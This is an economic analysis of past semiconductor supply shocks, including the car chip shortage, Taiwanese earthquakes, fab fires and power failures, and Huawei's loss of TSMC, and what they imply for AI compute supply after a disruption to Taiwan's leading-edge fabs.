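The shortage hurt some carmakers more than others. LMC estimated that Ford lost the most. Tesla's engineers rewrote software so its cars could use different chips, and reduced the number of chips each car needed. Several carmakers saved their chips for expensive models, raised prices and cut discounts, and some earned higher profits on fewer cars.

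The chip shortage explains only part of the fall in car production. The Chicago Fed cites a projection that the industry would build over 35 million fewer vehicles from 2020 through 2022 than it would have at its 2019 rate. About 14 million of that shortfall came in 2020, when factories and showrooms closed. S&P attributes 12.5 million lost vehicles over the next two years to the chip shortage. The remaining shortfall of at least eight million reflects other missing parts, a lack of workers, weak demand, and unannounced losses from the chip shortage. These shares are approximate because S&P measured losses against production plans, not 2019 output.

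### The ten-year setback

In early 2019, S&P expected the world to build and buy more than 100 million light vehicles a year as soon as 2022. By mid-2023 it did not expect this until after 2030, and it saw little chance of making up the production and sales lost from 2020 to 2022. It called this a setback of roughly a decade.

The chip shortage directly explains only a small part of the shortfall in vehicle production. Production had already fallen from 94.1 million in 2018 to about 88 million in 2019, before the pandemic. For 2023, S&P forecast 85.6 million, more than 14 million below the old target. If identifiable chip losses continued at their rate from the first half of the year, they would account for only about one million of that gap. S&P calls the shortage one of several causes, though among the most disruptive.

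The indirect effect could be larger. S&P estimated that the chip supply of mid-2023 could support 22 million vehicles a quarter, or 88 million a year. That was more than carmakers planned to build, but chips would have limited production again if demand had matched 2019 forecasts. High prices may also have driven some customers away permanently, and carmakers that had found they could earn more from fewer cars had little reason to increase production sharply.

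Even so, the setback is the difference between two forecasts, not a measured loss. Such comparisons can quickly go wrong. After the Thai floods, IHS forecast a hard-drive recovery that never came. S&P's claim that the car sales were lost for good is plausible, since a household that keeps its old car for two more years does not then buy two new ones. But separating lost purchases from postponed ones would require sales data from well after 2023.

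The delay is long mostly because the car industry grows slowly. It needed to grow only 1.5% a year to go from 94.1 million vehicles in 2018 to 100 million in 2022. At that rate, an industry 15% below its trend is almost 11 years behind. With the same shortfall, AI chip production growing 2.5-fold a year would be about two months behind.

Total car production looks like a level drop, with a shortfall that S&P expected to last. The part that S&P attributes to chips, which is the relevant part for a supply shock, is a temporary outage that shrank from 11% to 1% in about two years.

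### New capacity and the glut of 2023

Chipmakers responded to the shortage with record investment. They spent an estimated $148 billion on plant and equipment in 2021, 30% more than in 2020, and announced 39 new fabs. Sales of chip-making machines rose 44% to $102.6 billion, according to SEMI (2022). SEMI's *200mm Fab Capacity Set to Surge 21% to Mitigate Supply-Demand Imbalance* (2022) projected 25 new lines for the older 200 mm wafers between 2020 and the end of 2024. That is capacity growth of about 4% a year, faster than the 2% quoted for mature chips but still slow.

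The Semiconductor Industry Association puts the average time to build a fab at 18 to 24 months, while the Chicago Fed says new capacity can take three to five years to come on line. The two figures probably have different end points, since chipmakers still have to install and adjust their processes in a finished fab. The association projected that chipmakers would add over 20% to their capacity between January 2020 and January 2022, and three quarters of that was running by October 2021. Given the building times, they must have started most of these projects before the shortage, so buyers' relief in the first year came from expansion already under way.

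Projects started in early 2021 were due from the second half of 2022, and by then demand was falling. Chip sales in the last quarter of 2022 were 14.7% lower than a year earlier. In April 2023, Gartner (2023) said an oversupply of chips was raising inventories and lowering prices. Wafer shipments fell 14.3% in 2023, which SEMI (2024) attributed to weak demand and customers using up their inventories. By the first quarter of 2024, shipments were 24% below their peak.

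Deloitte expected fab utilization to drop below 70% in the last quarter of 2023, from around 95% during the shortage, according to Circuits Assembly's *Chip Sales Look to Bounce Back in 2024*. The fabs that opened late deepened the glut but did not start it. Wafer shipments in that quarter were 20% below the peak. If shipments are a fair guide to output, falling output accounts for roughly three quarters of the drop in utilization, and added capacity accounts for the rest.

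Memory sales fell 28.9% in 2023, but sales of microcontrollers, the type of chip that carmakers had struggled most to buy, rose 11.4%. An average for the whole industry would hide both the glut in memory and the continuing scarcity of microcontrollers.

Wafer shipments in 2025 were still 12% below their 2022 total, at 12,973 million square inches (SEMI, 2026), and SEMI (2025) does not expect a new annual record until 2028. This pattern is better described as a boom in orders followed by a long bust than as lasting damage from the shortage, and it coincided with the fastest growth in AI compute on record. The number of chips sold is no better as a guide to AI compute. An estimated 1.05 trillion chips were sold in 2025, fewer than in 2021, according to DQIndia's *Delloite presents 2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*.

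### Who gets supply when AI buyers pay most

Carmakers bought only about 8.6% of the world's chips by value in 2021 and had little power to get chips before phone and computer makers did. AI companies are in a much stronger position. Deloitte expects AI chips to bring in nearly $500 billion in 2026, about half of all chip revenue.

Memory is the clearest case of AI buyers displacing others. Prices of high-end memory halved in 2022 and sales fell again in 2023, so makers had good reason to be cautious about expanding. When AI demand outgrew supply in 2025 and 2026, they favoured data centres. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to serve larger customers in faster-growing markets. Micron says the high-bandwidth memory used for AI needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of data, so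 a wafer switched from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory yields only about a third as much.

The dispute over Nexperia in autumn 2025 had a different cause. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. After the Dutch government intervened in its management, China blocked exports from the Chinese plant that packages most of its chips. Less than four weeks later, Honda stopped production at a car factory in Mexico. AI buyers were not competing for these chips, and carmakers could not have freed the blocked supply by offering more money.

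### Applying the episode to compute

If a disaster destroyed part of the world's leading-edge capacity, AI companies could try to outbid phone and PC makers for what was left. Suppose AI chips take a share a of leading-edge capacity before the shock, and a share L of all that capacity disappears. If AI buyers obtained everything that survived, their supply would fall by

1 − (1 − L)/a

With L at 60% and a at 50%, AI chip output would fall by only 20%. With a at 80%, it would fall by 50%. If a is smaller than the surviving share, AI buyers might lose nothing. These best cases assume that the surviving fabs can make AI chips and that other customers give up all their supply. In practice, contracts and governments would protect some of those customers. AI buyers can also take this supply only once, so as AI's share of leading-edge production grows, less is left to take from others.

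In 2020, chipmakers moved capacity from chips for cars to chips for electronics within months, so a forecaster could reasonably assume that reallocation takes less than a year when a fab already makes both kinds of product. TSMC also screened its customers, which shows that a supplier may ration by need as well as by price.

Hoarding affects the first year of a shock most. The 2020–2022 shortage suggests that orders could exceed real demand by around 45%, and that buyers would try to add a month or more of stock just when supply was lowest. Large AI companies would probably be better at this than small ones. Hoarding would delay some of the world's compute, but it would not change how many chips the fabs produced.

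The dates of the expansion suggest that capacity ordered after a shock is unlikely to add much supply for at least about two years, though projects already under way could deliver sooner. Supply may catch up even more slowly because owners who remember the 2023 glut may hesitate to build for orders that could disappear before the fab opens.

The shortage provides almost no evidence about how deep a shock would be or how quickly production would be repaired. The Texas fabs and Naka restarted within months, and the world had more chip-making capacity when the shortage ended than when it began. Carmakers were competing for a growing supply of chips, whereas the loss of Taiwan's fabs would leave AI companies competing for a much smaller one.

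## Shocks closer to advanced chips: Taiwanese earthquakes, lost inputs and Huawei's loss of TSMC

The Thai floods, the Naka earthquake and the chip shortage of 2020–2022 mainly affected hard drives and mature chips. Several smaller shocks are better evidence about the fabs that make AI chips, because they hit TSMC itself, large memory plants, or materials that most chipmakers need. The Chinese electronics company Huawei suffered a different kind of shock in September 2020, when it lost access to the leading-edge processes that its best chips depended on. The fabs kept running those processes for other customers.

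### Earthquakes at TSMC's fabs

On 21 September 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake cut the power to the Hsinchu science park, where TSMC had six of the 28 fabs. TSMC (1999) reported that its buildings, water and ventilation had withstood the shaking, and that standby power had let it shut down its machines in an orderly way. But it needed full power to make chips. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC had a quarter of its usual electricity on the third day and all of it on the fifth.

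Production resumed a few days after the power came back. Staff had to check gas lines and inspect machines, and TSMC brought in engineers from its equipment suppliers to help. Semiconductor Digest puts wafer production at 20% of normal on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth. The 90% figure probably describes machines rather than output, because TSMC announced on the eighth day that 90% of its equipment was ready for production but expected the movement of wafers through its fabs to reach only 80% by the end of the month. It estimated that it would scrap 28,000 wafers and lose NT$2.8 billion in sales, about two weeks' worth.

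UMC, another Taiwanese foundry in the park, returned to its previous output on 1 October, ten days after the earthquake. UMC (1999) put its losses at 25% of a normal September's revenue and 12.5% of a normal October's. That is about eleven days of sales, slightly more than the length of the outage, even though the fabs were partly running for some of that time. Scrapped wafers, which UMC put at less than 10% of those in production, can explain the difference.

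The earthquake of 3 April 2024 had a magnitude of 7.2, but TSMC restarted much faster. More than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours, and all were by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The fabs kept their power this time, and the company's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips, were undamaged. TSMC expected to make up most of the lost production in the same quarter.

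A weaker earthquake did more damage on 21 January 2025. It had a magnitude of 6.4 but struck closer to TSMC's fabs in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. Fab 18, which makes 3 nm and 5 nm chips, was fully running again two days later, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025). Supply-chain sources quoted there said Fab 18 had lost 25,000 to 30,000 wafers and Fab 14, an older plant for mature chips, had lost over 30,000 more. TSMC (2025) put its loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, compared with NT$3 billion in 2024.

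TSMC also said its revenue for the quarter would be near the bottom of its forecast range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion. If it had been on track for the middle of that range, the earthquake reduced its revenue by at most $0.4 billion, or about a day and a half of sales. It left its full-year forecast unchanged.

In 2025 TSMC could make up lost production partly because it had slack. TrendForce estimated that TSMC's mature lines in Tainan were running at 70–80% of capacity, and that customers were ordering most of the advanced wafers to build up stock. A fab running at full capacity has no spare machine time to replace scrapped wafers. Since TSMC's leading-edge capacity has become a bottleneck for AI chips, a similar earthquake now would probably cause a loss that the company could not make up within the year.

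### Scrapped wafers and lost capacity

As at Naka in 2022, an outage costs a fab both machine time and the unfinished wafers it ruins. The total loss, in days of normal output, is roughly

D + s × T

where D is the number of days without production, s is the share of unfinished wafers that the fab has to scrap, and T is the number of days a wafer takes to go through the fab. If a wafer takes 90 days, a two-day stoppage that ruins a tenth of the unfinished wafers costs 11 days of output. If it ruined all of them, it would cost 92 days, even with every machine intact. (The formula assumes that the fab has no spare capacity for catching up.)

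Two power failures at Toshiba's memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, show how large the second term can be. On 8 December 2010, a voltage drop interrupted power for 0.07 seconds. The plant was almost back to normal two days later, according to Robert Charette, who writes on technology risk for IEEE Spectrum, but Toshiba expected to ship 20% less flash memory for two months, a loss of about 12 days of output. Downtime accounts for two of those days, and a wafer takes two to three months to make, so the plant must have scrapped roughly 11–17% of its unfinished wafers.

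The loss also reached buyers late. Toshiba expected no effect on shipments in December, a drop of up to 20% in January and February, and a return to normal output in March, according to TrendForce's *1H’Dec. mainstream MLC NAND Flash contract price rebounded 3-11%* (2010). TrendForce estimated the loss at up to 5% of world flash supply in the first quarter, and the Wall Street Journal, cited by Charette, estimated 7.5%. These estimates are consistent because they cover different periods. Toshiba had 35.4% of the market, so losing 20% of its shipments would cut world supply by about 7% for two months, or just under 5% over a quarter. *Slowing Moore’s Law* applies the 20% and the 7.5% to the whole quarter, which overstates the loss by about half.

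The second failure, on 15 June 2019, lasted 13 minutes and affected all five fabs on the site. Western Digital, which shared the plant's output, expected to lose about six exabytes of flash memory, mostly in the following quarter. This was thought to be about half of its quarterly supply (Shilov 2019, *Western Digital*). Almost all the equipment was working again by the end of July, more than six weeks after the failure.

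The 2019 outage caused both scrapped wafers and lost capacity. Western Digital's costs of $315–339 million included damaged machines, and TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019) reported that some facilities were still not back to normal after two weeks. Estimates of the loss to world supply range from about 16% for a quarter (*Slowing Moore's Law*) to about 25% (the storage news site Blocks and Files).

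Prices reacted little for such a large loss. In 2019 TrendForce expected contract prices for the main types of flash memory to keep falling, only more slowly, because makers and buyers both held large stocks. By contrast, contract prices rose 3–11% in the first half of December 2010, when the expected loss was at most 5% of a quarter's supply. Prices after a short outage may therefore reflect inventories more than the amount of production lost.

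Memory makers had similar losses in the 2024 earthquake. Micron estimated its loss at 4–6% of a quarter's supply of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, according to TrendForce's *Micron Expects 4-6% Quarterly DRAM Supply Impact Post Taiwan Earthquake* (2024). One of its Taiwanese plants reportedly scrapped over 60% of its unfinished wafers, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*. TrendForce considered Micron and three other memory makers fully operational by 8 April, but three days later Micron said its production had not fully recovered. TrendForce estimated the total loss at about 1% of the world's DRAM output for the quarter.

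These outages have little effect on long-run compute. Suppose the AI industry loses two weeks of chip production in an accident, and production then returns to its trend. The stock of compute is two weeks behind at first. After a year of 2.5-fold growth, the missing chips amount to a delay of less than six days.

### Why these fabs restarted so quickly

In each of these outages, the company kept its building, nearly all its machines, its trained staff and its established manufacturing process. It had to restore power, check gas and water lines, inspect and readjust the machines, and run test wafers. It did not have to order new lithography machines, which may take a year or more to arrive, or relearn how to get a good yield.

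Preparation has shortened recovery work. After the 1999 earthquake, a SEMI inspection team found that few foundries had bolted their machines to the floor, so the machines could slide or topple. Most cleanroom damage was in rooms that did not meet industry guidelines. TSMC now anchors its machines and isolates them from shaking, according to its annual report for 2024, and uses dampers and an early-warning system, according to Fortune (2024). But comparing the 1999 and 2024 earthquakes cannot show how much these measures helped, because the 1999 earthquake also cut off electricity for days.

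TSMC's sites had no structural damage in 1999, 2024 or 2025, and another earthquake in December 2025 had a negligible effect on quarterly output, according to TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*. These cases show that a moderately severe earthquake is unlikely to cause a compute shock. Like Naka's recovery, they can't be used to estimate how long it would take to replace a destroyed fab.

### Resin in 1993: a price shock with little lost output

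On 4 July 1993, an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made about 60% of the world's supply of an epoxy resin that chipmakers used in the plastic cases around most chips. Memory prices jumped within weeks. The Chicago Tribune's *Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic* (1993) reported that the average open-market price had risen from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. Large computer makers paid less, but their average price had also risen, from $37 in May to $55.

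Tech Monitor reported in August that most chipmakers had one or two months' supply of resin, and that Sumitomo had stocks of its own. Rival resin makers had been running well below capacity, and several raised production. The market analyst Jim Handy, quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, recalled that the industry had identified plenty of substitutes within a week.

Sumitomo first expected to need at least six months to resume production, but it did so after about five. The Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* attributed the jump in memory prices to the expectation of a shortage. The accident entry *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum*, by Wakakura and Tamura, describes the effect on the electronics industry as limited. World chip sales were on course to grow 29% that year.

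The resin shortage may still have reduced chip output. Trio-Tech, a Californian chip-testing company, said the shortage kept its customers from making their normal volume, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trio-Tech’s Earnings Dip Tied to Epoxy Shortage*. But Trio-Tech's revenue fell only 5% in the quarter to 24 September, and the company had a reason to blame an outside event for its lower profits.

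The memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, more than two years after the explosion. Handy thought the explosion had set off a shortage that was already developing, and that other factors made it last. Demand was rising quickly, since new PCs came with about twice as much memory as a year earlier. High prices outlasted the physical damage, as they did for hard drives after the Thai floods.

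The case also shows why outside firms may be slow to add capacity after an accident. Dow, an American company, had stopped making the resin in 1991 because of Japanese competition. It considered restarting a plant in Texas, but would not do so unless it was assured of a profit, because Sumitomo might return and undercut it. After the loss of a fab, a potential competitor would face the same risk and have to spend billions of dollars, unless a government or a large customer guaranteed its sales.

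### Asahi Kasei's fab: a plant that did not come back

In October 2020, a fire burned for three days at an Asahi Kasei Microdevices fab in Nobeoka, Japan. The fab made chips that convert sound between digital and analogue form for audio equipment, and chips for the oscillators that keep time in other electronics. The fire stopped all production, brought down part of the structure and severely damaged the fifth floor.

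Renesas made replacement chips using spare capacity on the older 200 mm line at Naka, according to SemiMedia's *Nikkei* (2021). It had delivered the first samples by January 2021, and volume production was possible by the spring, according to Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire*. Moving production therefore took around half a year, even for mature chips and with another company's fab available.

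More than a year after the fire, contractors were making only some of the fab's products, and Asahi Kasei gave no date for the fab's return, according to Evertiq's *AKM provides an update on its fire damaged fab*. By February 2022, 16 months after the fire, the company had not decided whether to rebuild, according to the audio trade site Strata-gee. Customers of Naka, whose building survived, waited only six months for normal supply.

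The plant lost all of its production, possibly permanently. Buyers' supply fell sharply, then partly recovered as other companies' fabs replaced some of the lost output, at a speed that depended on their spare capacity. The damage is a useful lower bound for the loss of a leading-edge fab, which has far fewer possible substitutes.

### The threat to gas and helium in 2026

The Middle East conflict of 2026 threatened two inputs that all of Taiwan's fabs share, electricity and helium. Taiwan generates nearly half of its electricity from natural gas, almost all of which arrives by ship as a liquid. About a third of that gas came from Qatar before the conflict, and Taiwan's rules required only about 11 days of stocks. Qatar also produced around a third of the world's helium, a by-product of natural gas that chipmakers use to cool wafers and find leaks.

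A natural gas shortage could do much more harm than a damaged fab because it could cut the power to many fabs at once. The fabs could shut down in an orderly way if they had warning, as TSMC did in 1999, and save most of their unfinished wafers, but they could not produce again until the power came back. A helium shortage would take longer to affect production, since chipmakers hold stocks, can recycle part of what they use and can outbid buyers such as party-balloon suppliers.

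TSMC's results show no sign of a large loss of output. In the third quarter of 2026, its net profit set a record for the sixth quarter in a row. Higher prices could hide a small fall in the number of wafers, but probably not the effect of weeks of power cuts. The episode is best treated as a near miss. It shows that one distant event can threaten every fab on the island, but provides no evidence about how production would recover.

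### Huawei without TSMC

Huawei designed its own phone processors and had TSMC make them. In May 2020, the United States barred foundries that used American technology from making Huawei's designs without a licence. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September, which left the company without a leading-edge foundry. Its last phone processor from TSMC, the Kirin 9000, used a 5 nm process that was then the most advanced in volume production.

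#### Phones

Huawei shipped 240.6 million phones in 2019 and 189 million in 2020, according to IDC. It shipped about 35 million in 2021. This 85% fall overstates the effect of losing TSMC, because in November 2020 Huawei sold its cheaper Honor brand, which had been shipping about 70 million phones a year. Excluding Honor, Huawei's shipments fell about 80%, from roughly 170 million to 35 million.

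Other restrictions contributed to this fall. Since 2019, Huawei had been unable to put Google's apps on new phones, which hurt its sales outside China. It could still use stockpiled processors, and from 2021 it bought 4G processors from the American company Qualcomm, but it could not get the 5G versions that buyers of expensive phones wanted. The shortage of advanced processors was probably the main cause of the collapse in China, where the missing Google apps made no difference.

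Huawei returned to 5G phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. The analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found a processor that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made on a 7 nm process. By 2025 Huawei was again the largest seller of phones in China, with shipments of about 47 million, according to IDC. But that was only a little over a quarter of what it shipped worldwide in 2019, excluding Honor phones.

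Huawei's phone sales fit a drop in level followed by slow, partial catch-up. World phone sales hardly grew over this period, so the 2019 level is a reasonable estimate of what a mature company would have sold each year without the shock, though Huawei had been gaining market share and might have sold more.

#### Chip quality

The shock to Huawei's processors had a different shape. SMIC's 7 nm chip of 2023 was about five years behind TSMC, which had begun volume production at 7 nm in 2018. It was a generation behind the 5 nm chip Huawei had sold in 2020. In late 2025, TechInsights found that Huawei's Mate 80 phones used a chip made with a newer SMIC process. That process was denser than SMIC's 7 nm process but still clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

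More than five years after the cut-off, Huawei had therefore not regained the manufacturing process it had lost. This is a drop followed by a growth pause of at least five years, with no catch-up to the frontier. The late-2025 process falls between TSMC's 2018 and 2020 processes, so a chip made on it in 2026 comes six to eight years after TSMC first offered something similar.

Huawei's AI chips also lag Nvidia's. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap gave the Ascend 950, its AI chip for 2026, a speed of one petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations a second) at 8-bit precision. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reaches about two. Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by linking more of them together. A country or company in this position can still build large AI systems, but it needs more chips, wafers and electricity to get the same compute.

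#### How far the comparison goes

In some ways Huawei had it easier than the victims of a Taiwan disaster would. The Chinese government paid for much of the effort, and the third round of its national chip fund alone raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. SMIC had years to buy foreign machines before the United States and its allies tightened their export controls, and it could hire engineers trained abroad. Huawei had its stockpile, and its products also used AI processors that an intermediary obtained from TSMC, until TSMC discovered this in 2024. All this help depended on the chip industry still working in the rest of the world.

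In other ways Huawei's position was worse than the industry's would be after a disaster in Taiwan. Export controls kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC had to print its finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and lowers the yield. After a disaster in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel could still buy those machines, and they already have leading-edge processes. Huawei's five-year pause therefore shows how long it can take to replace a lost process under an embargo, but it would be too pessimistic as a default for the whole industry.

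The world's supply of chips did not fall when Huawei lost access to TSMC. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, and other customers quickly took over the capacity. Huawei's experience can help a forecaster estimate how quickly someone without access to TSMC can rebuild chip quality, but not how the world would replace TSMC's volume.

### The cases side by side

In these cases, recovery time depended more on what survived than on how much production initially stopped. Companies whose machines remained usable recovered in days or weeks, while Renesas needed months because it had to repair its machines. Asahi Kasei lost its plant building and still didn't have the plant back more than a year later. Huawei had not replaced TSMC's manufacturing process five years after losing access to it.

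| Case | Supply lost | Time to recover | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai floods, 2011 | 30% of world hard-drive shipments in the first quarter | Two quarters to within 9% of trend; two years for the price of a gigabyte | Temporary drop in shipments; two-year pause in price |
| Renesas' Naka fab, 2011 | Source of 20% of world car microcontrollers | Six months | Temporary outage |
| Chip shortage, 2020–2022 | No fall in total chip output; 11% of car production in 2021 | About two years | Temporary outage for cars |
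| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | About two weeks of TSMC's sales | About ten days at UMC | Short outage |
| Taiwan earthquake, 2024 | About 1% of world DRAM output for a quarter; little at TSMC | Three days for TSMC's machines | Short outage, mostly made up at TSMC |
| Taiwan earthquake, 2025 | At most about 2% of TSMC's quarterly revenue | Two days at its 3 nm and 5 nm fab | Short outage |
| Yokkaichi power failure, 2010 | Up to 5% of world flash memory for a quarter | Two days for machines; under three months for shipments | Delayed, temporary drop |
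| Yokkaichi power failure, 2019 | About 16–25% of world flash memory for a quarter | Over six weeks for machines | Temporary outage |
| Sumitomo explosion, 1993 | 60% of one resin; little chip output | Five months | Price spike |
| Asahi Kasei fire, 2020 | One fab's entire output | Fab still closed after 16 months | Lasting loss of the fab, partly replaced elsewhere |
| Gas and helium threat, 2026 | No visible loss at TSMC | – | Near miss |
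| Huawei's loss of TSMC, 2020 | About 80% of phone shipments, excluding Honor; all access to leading-edge processes | Neither regained by the end of 2025 | Level drop in phones with partial catch-up; drop and long pause in chip quality |

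## What changes when the lost factories make leading-edge logic

Before using the shape of a past shock, a forecaster should check whether the conditions that produced it would also hold for leading-edge logic. Seven conditions account for most of the differences in recovery between the past cases. The table lists them as questions, and its last column covers a scenario in which a war, a blockade or a disaster stops most of Taiwan's fabs.

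| Question | Hard drives, 2011 | Naka, 2011 | Chip shortage, 2020–2022 | Leading-edge logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could owners repair the machines? | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, after most local outages | After a blockade, but not after heavy bombing |
| Did the staff stay? | Yes | Yes, with outside help | Yes | Uncertain in a war |
| Was there spare capacity elsewhere? | Very little | Very little | Almost none | Some, at Samsung and Intel |
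| Could buyers use a substitute? | Often, another maker's drive | Rarely | Sometimes, after a redesign | Mostly after a redesign |
| Could toolmakers supply replacements? | No sign of a limit | Mostly repairs | Older machines were scarce | One company makes the key machine |
| Was the product growing quickly? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did the cause end? | Within weeks | Within minutes | When demand fell | Perhaps not for years |

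### Machines, staff and the end of the cause

The shock is likely to be a temporary outage if owners can repair their machines, and a growth pause or a lasting drop if they have to replace them. The best small example of replacement is the March 2021 fire at Renesas's Naka fab. *United States, Taiwan, and Semiconductors* (2023), from the US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute, reports that the fire destroyed 23 machines and that Renesas regained 88% of the lost capacity in a little over two months. But Renesas needed machines for only one fab, whereas after heavy damage in Taiwan, many fabs would be ordering from the same suppliers at once.

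A war could also disable fabs without destroying their buildings. Bloomberg Economics notes that Taiwan's military targets are close to its industry, so some damage to fabs may be unavoidable, and that cyberattacks could cut off their utilities. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would demolish its own fabs but consider sabotage of key machines more credible as a last resort. A sabotaged fab may need the same scarce replacement machines as a bombed one, so an intact building is weak evidence that production will restart soon.

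Even undamaged fabs might stay shut after the fighting. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) quotes TSMC's former chairman Mark Liu as saying that nobody could control the company by force, because its fabs depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, argues that China would lose access to those supplies if it invaded and so could not resume production. In the earlier cases, repairs could begin once the floodwater drained or the earthquake ended. After an invasion, sanctions could prolong the outage for as long as the political dispute lasted.

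Staffing would also differ, because none of the companies in the earlier cases lost its workforce. Bloomberg Economics expects that some engineers would be reluctant to work during a siege. Yadav and Reason note that advanced lithography machines might not run properly for even a day without skilled attention. They also consider an evacuation of key staff unlikely, since the organisers would have to identify who was irreplaceable. Losing these people would lengthen a pause. It would also make slower growth more likely, because many of them develop the next manufacturing processes.

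### Spare capacity and substitutes

If Taiwan lost all its advanced chipmaking capacity, the three leading foundries would keep about 38% of their combined advanced capacity, based on TrendForce's figures for late 2025. Samsung would have 21%, Intel 10%, and TSMC's Arizona site 7%, if 90% of TSMC's share is in Taiwan. Stratechery describes a lack of large customers as the biggest problem for Samsung's and Intel's foundries, so some of their capacity may be idle.

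However, Samsung and Intel could not simply take over TSMC's orders. In 2011 a PC maker could often fit a Seagate drive where it had planned to use one from Western Digital, but *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that one manufacturer's logic chips do not directly replace another's in a shortage. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) models this problem and finds that disruptions are costly when each chip fits only one product, because a surplus of one chip cannot cover a shortage of another.

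AI developers could also use chips made with older processes. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a frontier model this way would cost from less than 10 times to 20 times as much as with the newest chips. These chips might keep some important projects going, but they could not replace the lost volume.

Supply would therefore recover in steps. TSMC's Arizona fabs could keep making their existing designs if someone outside Taiwan could package the chips. Samsung and Intel could start making AI chips after designers had adapted the designs to a new process, which takes at least a year and probably longer. New fabs would start producing even later.

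Other customers already use much of Arizona's output. The site is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If a wafer yields 500 to 600 phone-sized chips, Apple's order takes up roughly 14,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, compared with the 20,000 a month TSMC originally planned to process in Arizona. AI companies could get more of this capacity only if Apple received less.

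In a war, the surviving fabs would also lose some output. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade cuts production of advanced electronics by 60%, close to Taiwan's share of advanced chips. For a war between the United States and China, it assumes a 75% cut outside China, because other chipmakers also lose Taiwanese materials and packaging, and fighting disrupts shipping. A forecaster who uses Taiwan's share as the depth of the shock would therefore underestimate the loss in a war.

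### A target that keeps rising

Production of AI compute is growing much faster than production of hard drives or car microcontrollers was in 2011, so replacing the lost fabs would still leave it far below its trend. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has the number of AI chips growing 1.65-fold a year and their efficiency 1.35-fold. Suppose those rates would have held without the shock, and chipmakers need three years to return to the old number of chips. Compute production would then be at 22% of its trend (1 ÷ 1.65³) if designs kept improving at the forecast rate during those years, and at 9% (1 ÷ (1.65 × 1.35)³) if they stopped improving.

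The first figure is the better starting point, because most AI chip designers work outside Taiwan. But some of the efficiency gains come from new manufacturing processes, so production could end up between the two figures if the industry had to fall back on an older process.

### The lithography limit

Leading-edge fabs depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, found that the Dutch company ASML had practically the whole market for them. A disaster in Taiwan would spare ASML's factories but could still slow their output, because lithography machines contain control chips.

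Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. That implies at least 0.19 gigawatts per machine per year, and the actual figure would be higher because there are fewer machines in the early years. If half the machines' time goes to AI chips, losing 100 machines for a year would remove at least 9 gigawatts, or about 30% of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026.

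A limit on deliveries creates a shape different from the usual four. Suppose the world has 100 machines, a war destroys 50, and ASML delivers 20 a year with or without the war. Losing half is realistic, since Yadav and Reason report that TSMC owns half of all ASML machines, but the delivery rate is only an illustration.

| Years after the loss | Machines without the loss | Machines after the loss | Shortfall |
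|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 140 | 90 | 36% |
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 25% |
| 10 | 300 | 250 | 17% |

The shortfall shrinks although ASML never works any faster, because the same 50 missing machines become a smaller share of a growing fleet. The fleet nevertheless stays two and a half years behind throughout. In general, the delay in years is

lost machines ÷ machines delivered per year

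If ASML delivered 40 machines a year instead, the delay would be 15 months. A forecaster who expects lithography to be the main limit should therefore express the loss in years of ASML deliveries and ask how much ASML could increase them. Neither the hard-drive industry nor Renesas depended on a single toolmaker in this way.

### Building a fab and filling it

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to Stratechery. He expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. McKinsey's *Strategies to lead in the semiconductor world* gives about a year for a significant expansion of an existing site and more than three years for a new one. Wei's later figure of five to seven years also includes developing the process.

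TSMC's site in Arizona provides the most relevant record of building leading-edge fabs away from Taiwan.

| Arizona fab | Progress |
|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | Announced in 2020, in volume production since late 2024 and contributing to profits by July 2026 |
| Second (3 nm) | Equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026, volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due from September 2027 |
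| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026, no public production date |

The equipment dates and the first fab's profits come from Chen. The second fab's production target and the fifth fab's groundbreaking come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

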